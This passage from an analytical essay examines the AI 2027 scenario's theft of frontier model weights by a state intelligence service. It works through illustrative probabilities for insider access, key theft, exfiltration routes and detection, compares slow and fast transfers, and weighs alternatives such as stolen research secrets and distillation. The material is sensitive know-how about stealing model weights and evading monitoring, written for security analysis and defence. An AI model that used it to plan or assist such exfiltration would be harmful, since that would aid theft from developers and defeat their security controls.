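**chance of the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅**

The probabilities in the next table are purely illustrative. The second column gives a chance for each of five steps. The last two columns split each chance into two cases, a company with weak security throughout and one with strong security throughout, assuming the steps are independent within each case.

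| Step | Average chance | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state has an insider with the right access | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| The attackers obtain the keys | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| They have a fast enough route out | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| Nobody blocks the transfer in time | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| The thief can run the model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All five | 13% | 55% | 1% |

Multiplying the average chances gives 13%. If OpenBrain is equally likely to be weak or strong, the chance of each step is the same as before, but the chance of the whole theft is the average of 55% and 1%, or 28%. The overall chance more than doubles because weaknesses occur together. A company that gives one administrator too much power has probably also neglected its outbound connections and its alarms.

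Dependence between the steps can raise the total to at most 50%, because the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. Dependence could also push the total below 13%, for example if stealing the keys sets off an alarm and the thief is then more likely to be blocked at a later step.

The strongest reply to the objection is that a state can finish some steps before it commits itself. It can spend years recruiting an insider, test the key theft on its own hardware and find a route out, then start only when all three are ready. In the example, an operation that began then would have a 54% chance of success, because only the last two steps would remain. The overall chance of a theft is lower, since the preparations might fail. The operation in AI 2027 follows years of infiltration, so it has already avoided many possible failures.

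A state may also be able to try more than one route. RAND's researchers note that their estimates apply to a single operation and that the odds rise with the number of attempts. Three independent attempts at 13% each would have about a 34% chance of at least one success. This helps explain why many specialists expect a theft eventually, but it is less useful for defending the scene in AI 2027, where Chinese intelligence expects to get only one try.

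The same multiplication can help the defender. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state had a 70% chance of getting through each layer, its chance of getting through all of them would be 49% at SL3, 24% at SL4 and 6% at SL5. Those figures hold only if the layers are independent, and layers that a single administrator's account can open count as one.

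### Why a thief might prefer speed

Intelligence services are usually patient, and a slow theft of Agent-2 would be much harder to detect. Copying 3 TB over 60 days means transferring 50 GB a day, an average of 4.6 Mb/s. That is less than the 70 GB of text a day that Rinberg's figures imply for OpenBrain's researchers. A quiet theft would also leave the spies in place to steal Agent-3.

Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) a year before AI 2027 appeared. He argued that the most advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose carefully. When attackers use a software flaw that nobody else knows about, defenders may discover and fix it, and a new one can cost millions of dollars. By stealing so conspicuously, the thieves in AI 2027 would risk losing the use of such a flaw and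 years of access.

They might still choose speed if no egress cap prevents it, because a slow theft has to stay hidden every day while a fast one only has to finish before somebody blocks it. If defenders have the same chance d of noticing the theft each day, then:

**chance of staying hidden for n days = (1 − d)^n**

With a 0.5% daily chance of discovery, again for illustration, a 60-day theft would finish undetected 74% of the time. At 2% a day, that falls to 30%. If a fast theft had a 60% chance of finishing before a block, as in the table, the slow one would be better only if the daily risk stayed below about 0.85%. A slow theft therefore suits a target that monitors its network badly, while a fast one suits a target that monitors well but responds slowly, which is roughly OpenBrain's situation.

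A slow transfer would also be a bigger disadvantage for China than it would be in ordinary espionage. With Agent-2's help, OpenBrain would make about six months of ordinary algorithmic progress during a 60-day transfer, and Agent-3 would have replaced the stolen model by the end. OpenBrain also updates the model daily, so a slow thief would need to find one saved checkpoint and copy all of it instead of collecting pieces of a changing model.

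### Easier things to steal

A state might need only research secrets, which are far smaller than the weights. Dean thought that even a fairly amateur attempt in 2024 might have obtained important secrets, for instance by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. Dean estimated that stealing secrets requires about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the figures given for the comparison, 1 kilobyte and 2 TB a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

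Developers can also get around the defenses through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distilling American models lets Chinese developers improve theirs faster without access to the weights. American chips generate the answers, so the developers can use their own chips for other work. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way, others can learn from that model.

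Both routes are real alternatives for a model that the public can use. They work less well for Agent-2. DeepCent can't send millions of questions to an unreleased model, and if it relied on stolen secrets, it would still have to train its own model with scarce computing power. DeepCent remains behind despite years of stolen secrets, which is why it wants the finished weights.

China may still not want a leading model badly enough to mount such an operation. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, listed weights among the things China might steal, alongside algorithms, practical knowledge of training, and chips. But Lohn also thought China appeared to have a different goal from American companies, which pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost. If Chinese leaders don't share the American companies' goal, they have less reason to devote a top-priority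 operation to stealing one model. AI 2027 assumes they come to share it by mid-2026, when they centralize the country's AI research and direct their intelligence services to target OpenBrain's weights.
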